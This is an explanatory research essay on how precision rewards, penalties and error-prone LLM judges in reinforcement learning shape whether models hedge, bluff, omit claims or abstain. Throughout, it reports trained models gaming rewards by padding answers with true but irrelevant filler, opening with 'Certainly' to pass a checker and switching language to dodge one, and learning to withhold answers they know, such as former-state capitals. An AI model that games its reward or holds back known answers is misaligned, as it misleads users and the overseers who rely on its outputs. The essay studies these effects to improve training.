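Answers can become vaguer without any change in accuracy scores. Goldsmith and colleagues recount an experiment by Fisher in which people described a filmed robbery, some right away and some after 40 days. The later reports contained as many statements as the early ones, and about 90% were correct in both cases, but the later statements were less precise.

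People also seem to have a minimum level of informativeness that they want their answers to meet. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little often gave answers they weren't confident in, because an answer vague enough to be safe would have been too uninformative. They could avoid this conflict by answering "don't know" when that option was available. A policy has such a minimum only if very vague answers receive less reward than silence.

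### When one flag condemns a whole answer

A long answer can also retreat by leaving claims out. Suppose an answer pays 1 whatever its length, and a single flagged claim brings the penalty on all of it. If the answer contains n true claims, and the judge wrongly flags each with probability α, independently of the others, it earns on average

$$1 - C\left[1 - (1-\alpha)^n\right].$$

With α = 0.02 and a penalty of 4, an entirely true answer earns 0.004 if it contains 11 claims and −0.08 if it contains 12. If "I don't know" earns 0, the answer with 12 claims earns less than "I don't know". The table gives the largest number of true claims an answer can contain without earning less than "I don't know".

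| Penalty, λ | α = 0.01 | α = 0.02 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 34 | 13 |
| 4 | 22 | 11 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 19 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

An answer with one claim still does better than silence. With α = 0.02 and a penalty of 4, it earns 0.9, and every further claim only adds risk. To be worth including, a second claim would have to add about 0.098 to the payoff, and a twelfth about 0.080. The required gain falls because a judge that has already flagged an answer can't penalize it again. It also falls if the judge's errors cluster, for instance on a topic the judge knows nothing about, because the same number of wrongful flags then hits fewer answers.

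*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* uses this all-or-nothing reward. A long answer gets 1 if the judge finds every claim supported and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for thin content and 0.2 for bad formatting. Training made the answers shorter. One model, MiMo-7B, went from 23.3 claims per answer to 15.9 on LongFact, a set of open-ended questions, and from 19.7 to 9.6 on requests for biographies.

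Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the model was right to begin with. For the second model, Qwen3-4B, multiplying the number of claims by the share that were correct gives the following average numbers of correct claims.

| Questions | Correct claims, before and after | Wrong claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 20.3 → 10.8 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Biographies | 4.8 → 2.7 | 11.8 → 2.5 |

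On biographies, the training removed far more errors than facts. On LongFact, it removed about five correct claims for every wrong one.

Qwen3-4B also learned to refuse about 30% of the biography questions. The evaluation counts a refusal as correct because it contains no false claim. If the training reward did the same, a refusal would earn at least 0.8, and a detailed answer would beat it only if the chance of every claim being accepted were above 80%.

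The researchers describe the brief answers as an evasive strategy and tried two other ways to discourage them. One rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the untrained model's, but this hardly increased the number of claims. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the untrained model's answer. This made the answers longer again but produced the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

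### Rewards for the share of accepted claims

A milder rule rewards precision, the share of an answer's claims that the judge accepts. One flagged claim then removes only a fraction of the reward, and there is no separate penalty. But adding a claim raises the expected reward only if that claim is more likely to be accepted than the average of the others, so dropping the weakest claim raises the expected reward however long the answer is. For example, four true claims with acceptance chances of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 have an expected reward of 0.81. Dropping the weakest raises this to 0.88, dropping the next raises it to 0.93, and the safest claim alone has an expected reward of 0.95.

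The shortened answers described in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* fit this pattern. The problem also arises without reinforcement learning. When the paper's team paired better and worse answers for another training method, the more factual answer was usually shorter, so they kept only pairs of similar length.

A model can also earn a reward for detail by giving correct but off-topic facts. In an early experiment, the team asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that specific details about his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both precision and detail, although it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

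Their final reward has a term for each concern:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + w\,\log(1+F) + \mu\,B.$$

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that the checker accepts. B is 1 if a language model rates the answer above a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights w (λ in the paper) and μ set how much detail and relevance, respectively, count toward the reward. An answer in the wrong format receives a reward of −1.

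The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also changes the incentive slightly. An extra claim raises the first term exactly when its chance of acceptance is higher than the term's current value. A single claim that is sure to pass scores 0.5, nine such claims score 0.9, and 49 score 0.98, so longer answers are rewarded somewhat as long as their claims are safe.

Now suppose a model has nine claims that the checker is sure to accept and a tenth, also true, that it accepts 60% of the time. Without the tenth, the first term is 9/10 = 0.9. With it, the average is 9.6/11, or about 0.873, a loss of 0.027. The detail term rises by log 11 − log 10, or 0.095, but only when the checker accepts the claim, so the average gain is 0.057w. Keeping the tenth claim pays only if

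$$w > \frac{0.0273}{0.0572} \approx 0.48.$$

At the detail weights the team tried (0, 0.01 and 0.1), the tenth claim would need an acceptance chance of about 90%, 89% and 81%, respectively, to be worth adding. Even at the largest weight, the threshold is about as high as the one that a penalty of 4 sets for a single claim. A safe but irrelevant tenth claim raises the first term to 10/11 and earns the full detail bonus. A model can therefore increase its reward by replacing a risky fact about Leon Wildes with a safe one about immigration law, unless the relevance term outweighs the gain.

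### What these rewards did in training

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o chose a trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Accepted claims | Rejected claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
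| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (w = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (w = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (w = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Accepted claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 in the precision-only run, so it doesn't show the loss of detail that the paper describes. The "+1" may be part of the reason. Detail did fall in the stage before reinforcement learning, from 23.5 accepted claims to 17.5, when the model learned to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question.

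Answers became less relevant under the precision reward. Adding a reward for detail improved both precision and detail but lowered the win rate to 36.9%, because the model padded its answers with general statements that were true but beside the point. The relevance term fixed this, and the team's main model uses it without any reward for detail. The padding returned at the highest detail weight.

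Amatya and colleagues could not independently reproduce these gains. On biographies, precision rose by 1.1 points while accepted claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. On general questions, precision rose by 2.8 points while accepted claims fell from 20.0 to 18.1. Their run used only 11% of the original training steps and updated a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights, so it is weak evidence against the full method.

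Their examples show that padding can earn a high reward. One trained model, asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, replied that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. A one-line "I don't know" would have scored 0 because it contains no claims, and the relevance term can change the total by at most 0.1.

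Amatya and colleagues call such true but irrelevant statements filler claims and found them in roughly two fifths of the long answers. The untrained model's biographies already contained about 1.4 accepted but irrelevant claims each, compared with 1.1 after training. Although the reward favored filler, this short training run didn't increase it.

The loss of detail is clearer in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which Li, Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the only factual part of the reward was the average truthfulness score of the claims, precision on the LongWiki benchmark rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall, which compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32, fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. On two other benchmarks, recall held steady, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only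 37% and 15% of the time.

Li and colleagues also tested a reward for the number of claims, starting from a different version of the model. With a factuality reward alone, that version reached 64.7% precision and 47.2% recall on LongWiki. With the claim-count reward added, recall rose to 61.6% and precision fell to 56.8%.

Leaving out doubtful claims can still be much better than refusing. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build the answer from the reliable steps. The answers of three Qwen models became 56–63% shorter, while their reasoning became only 3–13% shorter, so the models made most of the cuts when they wrote the answer. On a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims, an 8-billion-parameter model went from 65.6 to 69.1, while a version trained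 to abstain from whole answers scored 30.2.

None of these studies separates omissions caused by the judge's errors from omissions caused by the model's own errors. Nearly half of the untrained Llama model's claims failed the check, so many were probably real mistakes, and training with a perfect judge would also have made the model more selective. Even the correct claims that Qwen3-4B dropped on LongFact may have been low-confidence ones.

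The judge's share could be large. In the reproduction study, two authors checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If those rates held for the untrained model's biographies, which averaged 12.0 accepted and 15.6 rejected claims, VeriScore would have rejected about 32% of the claims that the evidence supported. This is a rough figure from a small sample, but close to the 30% in the opening case.

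An experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of a wrong verdict. They flipped the models' reliability labels at random and left the reasoning unchanged. The models left material out and gave shorter answers when reliable steps were marked as unreliable, and gave longer answers when unreliable steps were marked as reliable. The labels came from the models themselves, though, not from a judge.

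## When hedging does not pay

So far, hedges have scored zero or more. Many graders score them below zero, which gives a model trained on those scores more reason to bluff than to hedge. Whether the model bluffs or hedges depends largely on h, the reward for a hedge. If the model is certain of a true claim, hedging has a higher expected reward than asserting the claim when the judge's false-positive rate α is above (1 − h)/C. Lowering h therefore raises the false-positive rate above which hedging is the better choice.

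| Hedge pay, h | Critical α at a penalty of 4 | Critical α at a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| −4 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the opening case, where the judge flags 30% of true claims and the penalty is 4, hedging no longer maximizes reward once a hedge earns less than −0.5. If a grader scores "I don't know" as a wrong answer, then h = −λ and the critical α is 1 whatever the penalty. Raising the penalty on errors can't make a model hedge under this grader, because a hedge always gets the same penalty.

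### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10 and can give partial credit. Judging by its rubric, though, admitting ignorance may still score lower than a "fair" answer that contains falsehoods.

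According to *Honesty over Accuracy*, training on tasks with an answer key usually follows the same rule as these tests. Under this rule, λ and h are both 0, C is 1, and the critical α is 1.

Training on such tasks could offset a harsh honesty penalty elsewhere. Suppose a model is certain and right on every question. Its answers score 1 each when graded against an answer key and −0.5 on average when graded by the judge in the opening case, while "I don't know" scores 0 in both cases. If the model treats all questions alike, answering scores higher on average than "I don't know" as long as more than a third of the questions have an answer key. But a school mathematics problem is easy to distinguish from a question about recent news, so a policy can learn to answer the mathematics and decline the news.

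### How judges score hedged wording

Language models acting as judges sometimes mark down a correct answer because it sounds unsure. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, an early benchmark of this effect. Five models graded 2,000 answers to factual questions against a reference answer, with and without added phrases such as "I'm not sure". GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the correct answers that GPT-4 had written, but only 73.7% of them once they expressed doubt. The rate for Llama-3-8B, a small open model, fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo's rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%, and human graders were about equally accurate on both versions.

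For GPT-4o, hedging raised the rate of wrongful flags from 7.3% to 26.3%. With a penalty of 4 for each flagged answer and a reward of 1 for each answer that passes, plain answers would average about 0.64 and hedged ones about −0.32. A larger penalty would widen the gap because hedged answers are flagged more often.

A later study, *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026), shows how easily a badly worded test can produce such a result. In a pilot of 80 items, the judge accepted 95% of correct plain answers and 60% of correct hedged ones. Datta and Baitalik then noticed that some sentences, especially in Hindi, were unnatural or ambiguous. They rewrote them and built PolyJudge-Uncertain, a benchmark of 5,120 items. It has 320 questions, each in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), with a right and a wrong answer in both plain and hedged wording.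 In the full run, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 99.84% of correct plain answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones.

The preference for plain wording persisted only when the judge compared two answers side by side. When a plain answer and a hedged one were both correct, it chose the plain one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and declared a tie in the other four. But when the hedged answer was correct and the plain one was wrong, it chose the hedged answer in 1,277 of 1,280 cases.

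With this judge, adding "probably" barely lowers an answer's score when answers are scored one at a time, but lowers it a lot when they are compared in pairs. Suppose that a win earns 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and that all the answers are correct. A hedged answer loses to a plain one, and two answers of the same kind tie, so hedging lowers the reward by 0.5 whether the rival is plain or hedged. If a separate honesty check deducts D from flagged answers, and it flags 10% of correct plain answers and no hedged ones, hedging raises the expected reward only when 0.1 × D is more than 0.5, which means D must be above 5. If a grader instead scored each answer alone and took off 0.02 for the hedge, D would only have to be above 0.2.

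Datta and Baitalik tested only one judge, on short factual questions where the plainest answer is also the closest to the reference. On longer answers, a judge may penalize the level of detail. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o grade answers about South Korean fire-safety regulations against official replies, and compared its verdicts with human raters'. The humans accepted 72% of the answers, and GPT-4o rejected 15% of those.

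The judge was told to assess whether an answer was "sufficiently comprehensive", and Chae and colleagues say that it may reject answers that are correct but underspecified. When they examined the disagreements, however, they found that it mostly rejected answers that were more detailed than a brief official reply. One question was whether fire detectors could be left out of any part of an open-air vehicle ramp. The official reply named one exemption that might apply and advised consulting the local fire station. The model listed eight kinds of exempt location, which the humans accepted and the judge rejected. So a vague answer is not always safe with this judge, but a more detailed one can be riskier. A policy trained on its verdicts would do best by matching the level of detail in the official replies.

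### How often models decline

If training has mostly rewarded answering, models should keep answering even when the penalty for a wrong answer rises. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested this on 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for a wrong answer. On school mathematics, the models almost never abstained. On 1,273 medical exam questions, none abstained, although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, even a 6% error rate gives an average score of about −5, while always answering "I don't know" would score 0.

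The models were more cautious on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them when the prompt stated no penalty and on 20.8% when the penalty was 100. DeepSeek-Chat's rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. But on one mathematics problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question was ambiguous, that it could lose 5 points, and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, and still gave a wrong number.

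The prompt described a penalty, but the models weren't trained on it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models habitually answer, but weak evidence about what a penalty does during training. The same researchers did get models to decline through training.

Those models are now old, and recent ones vary widely. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge from late 2026, measures a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Partial answers and refusals lower it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro scored 88% on an older set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. OpenAI's rate fell less, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). However, Anthropic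 reports that its Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

The benchmark's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Combining this score with the other published figures gives a rough breakdown for two leading models and shows how they would rank at other penalties.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
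|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Declined or partly answered | 10 | 37 |
| Score at a penalty of 0 | 68 | 59 |
| Score at a penalty of 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score at a penalty of 4 | −20 | 40 |

Fable scores higher on plain accuracy because it attempts more questions. Carbon scores higher once the penalty for an error equals the credit for a correct answer, and at a penalty of 4, Fable would have done better by declining every question.

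A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model declines only the questions it can't answer. Argon is not among the top three on net score, so it scored at most 46. Given its 4% hallucination rate, it got at most about 48% of the questions right and declined or only partly answered at least about half. Its scores would be the same whether it didn't know those answers or knew some and held them back.

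### Telling an evasive hedge from an honest one

Some developers count evasive vagueness as a failure of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model), lists "epistemic non-cowardice" as a standard for honesty. This means not giving vague or heavily hedged answers to avoid controversy. The audit it describes also checks for important omissions and evasiveness on controversial topics.

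A rule that depends on why an answer is vague is hard to turn into a reward. A judge that sees only the text must give the same score to an honest hedge and a strategic one with identical wording. It can lower the scores of all hedges, but that also discourages the honest ones.

The table shows the credence above which a plain claim earns more expected reward than a hedge, for a penalty of 4 and a judge that misses 10% of false claims. The judge flags 2% of true claims on familiar topics and 30% on unfamiliar ones.

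| Hedge pay, h | Familiar topics | Unfamiliar topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | Never speak |
| −0.5 | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| −2 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

No single deduction for hedging works for both familiar and unfamiliar topics. Deducting 1 point per hedge brings the threshold on unfamiliar topics to 0.83, close to the 0.8 that a perfect judge would give without a deduction. But it lowers the threshold on familiar topics to 0.57, where a model would state claims with a 43% chance of being false.

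A large set of answers can reveal evasive hedging that a single answer can't. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing a model's accuracy and error rates across different confidence targets. Suppose a model declines a group of questions when told to answer only if it is more than 80% confident, then gets 95% of them right when told to make its best guess. If it had followed the instruction and its credences were accurate, it should have got at most about 80% right, so it was withholding answers it knew. The audit needs a reliable answer key and doesn't identify which individual hedges were evasive.

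### When each pressure is stronger

Bluffing earns more reward than hedging when a wrong answer scores only slightly worse than a hedge, as it does under accuracy grading or when a judge prefers confident wording. If flags carry a large penalty and hedging a true claim makes it much less likely to be flagged, strategic hedging earns more.

Much of the evidence that judges penalize hedges comes from judges that had a reference answer, which showed that the doubt was unnecessary. EMBER also included side-by-side comparisons without a reference. In these, GPT-4o picked the correct answer 93.3% of the time when neither answer was hedged and 88.3% of the time when only the correct one was, but these were tasks on which it could usually identify the correct answer unaided. A judge that mistakes a true claim for a false one may well rate "I'm not sure" above the claim. Hedging would then raise reward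 most on the claims that the judge is most likely to flag by mistake. None of these studies tests that case directly.

If the reward for hedging does vary in this way, one reward scheme can produce both problems in the same model. Suppose a hedge earns −0.5 on the familiar topics in the table above, where the judge can tell it was unnecessary, and 0 on unfamiliar ones. The model would then state familiar claims once its credence reached 0.68, rather than the intended 0.8, and would never state an unfamiliar claim, even one it was certain of. Its overall abstention rate could still look reasonable, because bluffing on familiar topics would offset excess hedging on unfamiliar ones.

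## Judges that reject true answers, and what a model learns from them

A judge with a low average error rate can still make a model withhold a whole class of true claims. Suppose one claim in ten is surprising, and the judge flags 40% of surprising true claims and 1% of ordinary ones. Its average false-positive rate α is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 5%. With a reward of 1 for an accepted claim, a penalty λ of 4 for a flagged one and no reward for a hedge, the critical α is 20%. A designer who knew only the average would therefore expect a model to state every claim it is certain of. But an ordinary true claim earns 1 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.95 on average, and a surprising one earns 1 − 5 × 0.4 = −1, so the model does best by stating every ordinary claim and hedging every surprising one.

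The judge would also look more accurate after the model's training, because the model would no longer make the surprising claims that the judge handled badly. The judge would flag only 1% of the true claims that remain.

None of this happens if the model can't distinguish surprising claims from ordinary ones. It then faces the 5% average on every claim, so it states them all. The harm therefore depends on which kinds of claims the judge gets wrong and whether the model can recognize them.

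### Where judges reject true answers

The judge described earlier had no reference answers when it rejected about half of the correct responses on the hardest problems. Supplying the correct answer doesn't always fix this, because some judges reject it.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models factual questions with deliberately wrong reference answers and asked them to grade answers against those references. An answer that agreed with the reference should have passed. When the wrong reference was a random item of the right type, such as Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, GPT-4o accepted only 14–43% of matching answers, depending on the question set. When the wrong reference was plausible, it accepted 60–80%. The newer GPT-5 accepted at least 98% in both cases.

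The judges could follow a reference that matched what they had learned in training. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own mistaken answer as the reference, that judge graded about as accurately as it did with the original reference. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced the loss of accuracy from random replacements by 30–40%, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss on three of the four sets of questions.

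The replacement references were false, so GPT-4o's objections were factually correct. But a judge that overrules a reference because it looks wrong would probably also overrule one that is true but surprising. Judges may be less likely to reject recent news than other surprising truths, since they deferred to the reference more readily on facts that change quickly.

Other judges rely too heavily on the reference solution. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark answers to school and university physics questions. Human markers had given 652 of these answers full marks. On those answers, the models deducted about 4–12% of the marks when given the correct solution or no solution, but 29–60% when the solution contained a deliberate error, such as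 a flipped sign or a factor of ten.

These results are compatible if judges rely on a reference only when it looks plausible. The faulty physics solutions looked much like correct ones, and the models had instructions to mark strictly against them, whereas many of the random replacements were absurd. So a judge with a reference can reject a true answer because the reference is wrong, or because the reference is right but looks wrong.

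### Judges that accept too much

Much of the evidence on model judges points to leniency instead. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges with human experts on more than 1,300 university-level proofs written by models. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. DeepSeek-V3 rejected valid proofs more often than any other judge, but it still failed only 12.3% of them and passed 39.6% of the flawed ones.

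A judge that is lenient overall can still be harsh on some kinds of true answer. In some fields, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs up to 0.20 higher than the experts did on a scale from 0 to 1, but in complex analysis it scored them 0.14 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in that field accept proofs that skip routine steps, while some judges require those steps.

A large penalty also magnifies the harsh errors. By the rule derived earlier, judge errors raise the credence needed for a plain claim when the penalty times the false-positive rate (λα) exceeds the missed-lie rate (m). At a penalty of 4, DeepSeek-V3's overall rates give 0.49 for λα and 0.40 for m. As a judge, it would therefore make a model hedge slightly more than a perfect judge would, even though its missed-lie rate is three times its false-positive rate.

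Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker errs more by accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones depends on what it tests and who built it. Programs that match a final answer against a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit they cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical answers, which accepted 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. If hedging earns no reward, any penalty above about 1.55 would give silence a higher expected reward than a correct answer under that judge.

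The direction of a judge's errors can also shift as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge, again without reference answers, whose detection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them got stronger.

The natural response to a lenient judge is to make it stricter, which also makes it reject more true answers.

### Random errors and patterned errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a judge's errors random if they depend only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if they also depend on something in the question or answer, such as its topic, its format or a particular word. A model can learn to avoid or trigger systematic errors, but not random ones.

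Training can withstand many random errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. A Qwen model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. A Llama model, however, collapsed when they reversed 30%. If a judge errs on 40% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, right answers pass 60% of the time and wrong ones 40%, so right answers still receive more reward on average.

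That ranking is enough when the judge scores every answer the model can choose, but not when a hedge has a fixed reward. With the same judge and a penalty of 4, a certainly true claim earns 1 − 5 × 0.4 = −1 on average, and a certainly false one earns 1 − 5 × 0.6 = −2. The true claim still ranks above the false one, but "I don't know" earns 0, which is more than either.

Yue and Vance ran into a version of this problem with an ordinary answer key. Their models earned 1 for an accepted answer and 0.5 for "I don't know". On NQ-open, one of their three sets of factual questions, the key recognized only certain wordings and rejected 37–39% of right answers, across all kinds of question. If the key rejected 38% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, a model would have to be about 80% confident, rather than 50%, before it could expect more reward from answering than from saying "I don't know".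 After training, Llama declined 70% of new questions and earned slightly less true reward than before.

Four of the six Qwen runs went further and answered "I don't know" to everything. The formula doesn't predict that, because an answer the model was certain of still earned 0.62 on average. Those four models also lost knowledge. When Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know", the models got 4% of new questions right, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

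When a judge's errors follow a pattern, a model can sometimes avoid them by changing only the form of its answer. Egashira and colleagues trained small models on decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common way of setting out formulas, the models stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as models trained with a perfect checker. A harsher checker in the same study rejected correct answers in English, and this led to the switch to Chinese that Gupta and Joshi describe. If a judge rejects the claim itself, changing the format or language won't help, and the model has to make a weaker claim, a different one or none.

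Models can also learn from patterns in what a judge wrongly accepts. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept anything containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with it, and training stalled before they had mastered the sums. A judge that passed any sentence containing "may" would create a similar incentive to hedge.

A pattern in which right answers get rejected affects a model's answers to new questions only if the model can recognize the pattern. In one set of runs, Yue and Vance rejected most of the right answers to eight recognizable types of question, and about 87% of the resulting change in behavior carried over to new questions of those types. When they instead rejected right answers to an arbitrary half of the questions of every type, only about 3% carried over.

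### A strict judge and the capitals of former states

These runs were part of a larger study of 814 runs, in which Yue and Vance trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer from memory or abstain, then tested them on new questions. Each run used GRPO and 750 training questions. The main judges were open models of about the same size as the trained ones. They received the question and the answer, but no reference answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The answer passed if this probability was above a chosen threshold.

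At a cutoff of 0.5, most of the judges were too lenient to teach the model to abstain, so Yue and Vance raised each judge's cutoff until the judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers.

The strictest setting makes false positives unavoidable. About 83% of Llama's answers on PopQA, another question set, were right before training. A judge that accepts only 35% of all the answers must reject at least 1 − 35/83, or 58%, of the right ones, however accurate it is. The judge rated many of the answers it rejected as probably correct. The judge Qwen3.5-9B, for example, gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because its cutoff for Llama's answers was about 98%.

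The judges were much less sure about states that no longer exist than about present-day ones. To see what the models had learned from this, Yue and Vance tested them on the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of them in the training questions. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training with the strictest version of the Qwen judge, it refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, including those of the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia and South Vietnam. It still named the capitals of Kazakhstan and the United States.

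Three other judges at the same strictness had similar effects. Across all four judges, the trained Llama models refused 89–98% of the former-state capitals that Llama had known and 1–6% of the present-day ones. The trained Qwen models refused 53–82% of the former-state capitals.

When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama models trained with the Qwen judge gave the correct capital in 94% of the cases where they had refused. Training had changed whether they answered but left most of this knowledge in place.

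### The twelve training answers

Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. To test whether such verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance copied the rejections of another judge, Mistral-Nemo, onto the training questions and stopped using a live judge. They then set the verdicts on the 12 correct answers by hand and changed nothing else.

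| Rejected, of the 12 answers | Former-state capitals refused by Llama | Former-state capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is an average of only two runs, and one Llama run refused 54% of the questions about capitals even though the grader had accepted all 12 answers. But for both models, every run in which the grader rejected all 12 answers had more refusals than any run in which it rejected none.

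The 12 verdicts mattered even more under a lenient grader. Yue and Vance repeated the test with Llama at a looser cutoff, where the grader accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals when the grader accepted all 12 training answers and 90% when it rejected them. It declined only 6–8% of the regular test questions in both cases, so its overall abstention rate did not reveal the difference.

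Strictness alone did less harm. As a control, Yue and Vance used an answer key that rejected right answers at random, often enough that the resulting models abstained about as much as those trained with the strict judges. Llama refused 50% of the questions about former-state capitals, and Qwen refused 19%. In another control, the grader rejected all answers to some types of question but accepted every right answer about a capital. Those models declined at least about two thirds of the regular test questions, but at most 2% of those about former-state capitals.

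The placement of the rejections also determined how selectively the model refused questions. When Yue and Vance kept the number of rejections the same but scattered them over arbitrary questions, Llama learned to avoid questions about capitals in general, refusing 95% of those about capitals of former states and 60% of those about capitals of present-day ones.

The effect extended beyond capitals. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama models trained with the strict judges refused to answer 83% of the questions that Llama had previously answered confidently and correctly. Models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

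Common summary figures don't show these losses, because strict judges changed which known answers the models withheld but barely changed how many. Across all the new questions, models trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100, while models trained with random rejections withheld 26.6.

A designer can look for the problem before training, without an answer key, by checking which kinds of confident answer the judge rejects. Among answers that an untrained model gave in at least 31 of 32 attempts, the judges rejected 75% of those about former states, compared with roughly 40–45% overall. Similar counts predicted fairly well which kinds of question Llama would refuse after training with the strictest judges, but they were almost no help at the looser cutoff.

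Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to reject the same right answers. On PopQA, when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges, at the same strictness, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers. Qwen then refused to answer 85% of the questions about former-state capitals, and Llama refused 95%. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar finding that nine more capable judges carried about as much information as two independent votes.

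### Comparing the results with the threshold

The critical α under these rewards is 50%, so when a model is certain, answering maximizes its expected reward only if the judge accepts more than half of the right answers. At the strictest cut, the judges accepted 13–45% of the models' right answers about former states and 54–92% of their right answers about present-day states. The formula therefore predicts that the models will stop naming the capitals of former states and keep naming those of present-day states, which is broadly what happened. The table shows the results for Llama.

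| Judge | Former states: judge rejects | Former states: model refuses | Present-day states: judge rejects | Present-day states: model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 87% | 98% | 14% | 1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 86% | 94% | 9% | 6% |
| Gemma-4 | 63% | 91% | 12% | 1% |
| OLMo-2 | 84% | 89% | 46% | 5% |

The judges' average error rates would have led to the wrong prediction. The judges rejected 56–59% of Llama's right answers on PopQA overall. That is above the critical 50%, so Llama should have stopped answering altogether, but it declined only 57–64% of new PopQA questions.

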